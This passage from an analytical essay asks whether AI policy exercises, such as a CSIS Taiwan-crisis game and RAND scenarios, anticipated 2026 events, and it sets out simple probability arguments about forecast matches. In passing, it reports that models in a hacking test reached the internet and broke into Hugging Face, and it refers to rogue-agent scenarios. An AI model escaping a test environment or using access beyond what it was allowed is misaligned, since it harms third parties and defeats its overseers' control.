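No official statement about the four responses seems to credit an exercise. It is easier to find an incident that influenced an exercise. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that models undergoing a hacking test had got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Later that month, on 21 July, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a game for members of two committees of the House of Representatives. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, by Benjamin Jensen and Emily Harding, cites the incident as a reason for the game.

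The members of Congress played Washington in a fictional Taiwan crisis set in 2027, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese operations played Beijing. Both sides divided tokens among ten possible targets, and a side won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. The agent first hit West Coast ports, causing delays of three to five days. It then attacked the logistics software and data that the Americans had left unprotected.

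Jensen and Harding say the game showed how well an agent can mimic Beijing. They point out that its moves resemble real Chinese operations, but the agent learned from operations of that kind, so the resemblance is unsurprising. Nobody tested it on a Chinese decision it hadn't seen. The lesson that AI-based logistics need protection also comes partly from the game's design, since the designers made AI systems five of the ten targets.

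They link the game to several measures in Congress, including longer-lasting legal support for sharing cyber threat information and an extension of state and local security grants. One bill they support dates from June, before the game, so the game can't have inspired it. The game might still win votes for the bills, because people who can vote on them played. If a member cited the game in a hearing or changed position after it, that would be evidence of influence.

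### Why matches found afterwards prove little

Someone who reads the exercise reports and then searches a year of news for parallels will almost certainly find some. Smith and colleagues list seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks, or 19 items. Suppose each had a one in ten chance of resembling some event of the following year by luck. If these chances were independent, the probability of at least one match would be

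1 − 0.9^19 ≈ 86%.

The items overlap, so the true figure would be somewhat lower for this report alone. But RAND had nine scenarios, and there were far more than four AI events in 2026. Cyber Surprise put China ahead, while Two Moonshots had an American company claim a breakthrough. Anyone who chose between them afterwards could report a hit whichever country moved first.

A match also means little if it would have happened anyway. Its strength as evidence depends on a ratio:

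strength = P(match if the exercise is a good guide) / P(match if it is not)

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. RAND had also based the European scenario on an international scientific report on AI safety. An informed person might have put the chance of a rise in AI-assisted attacks at 95% if the exercise was a good guide and 90% if it was not. The ratio is 1.06, so the match is almost no evidence that the exercise was a good guide. For the channel to Beijing, the figures might be 50% and 30%, a ratio of about 1.7. Someone who began with even odds that Robot Insurgency was a good guide should move to about 63%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why even the best match should change minds only modestly.

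Misses can be weak evidence too. If Robot Insurgency's designers thought a deadly attack by rogue agents had a 5% chance in the period, they would have expected no attack. The absence of an attack counts against only those who thought one likely, and RAND gave no probability.

### Writing conclusions down first

Smith and colleagues published the back-channel recommendation in 2025, so RAND could not have invented it after the summit. But they didn't say how likely such a channel was, by what date it might open, or what would count as one.

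An organiser could ask each player, before and after the exercise, how likely it is that the United States and China will publicly agree on a channel for AI incidents by the end of 2026. Suppose the average estimate rises from 30% to 60%, and the agreement happens. The squared error of that average, a standard score for forecasts, falls from 0.49 to 0.16. If similar people who only read a briefing paper went from 30% to 55%, their error would fall to about 0.20, so most of the players' improvement would have come from the information rather than from playing.

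Players could answer one question correctly by luck, so organisers would need dozens, including some they expect to resolve as "no". They should also record the assumptions they built in, such as which country leads, and grade those separately from the players' answers. The AI 2027 team came closest to this when it graded its own predictions.

Even organisers who aim only at preparedness can write a diagnosis as a prediction that could prove wrong. For example, players might conclude that a company's warning about a rogue agent would not reach the head of government within a day. In Australia, such a warning took nine days. A government that had written down this prediction could have tested it the following week by emailing its own inboxes.
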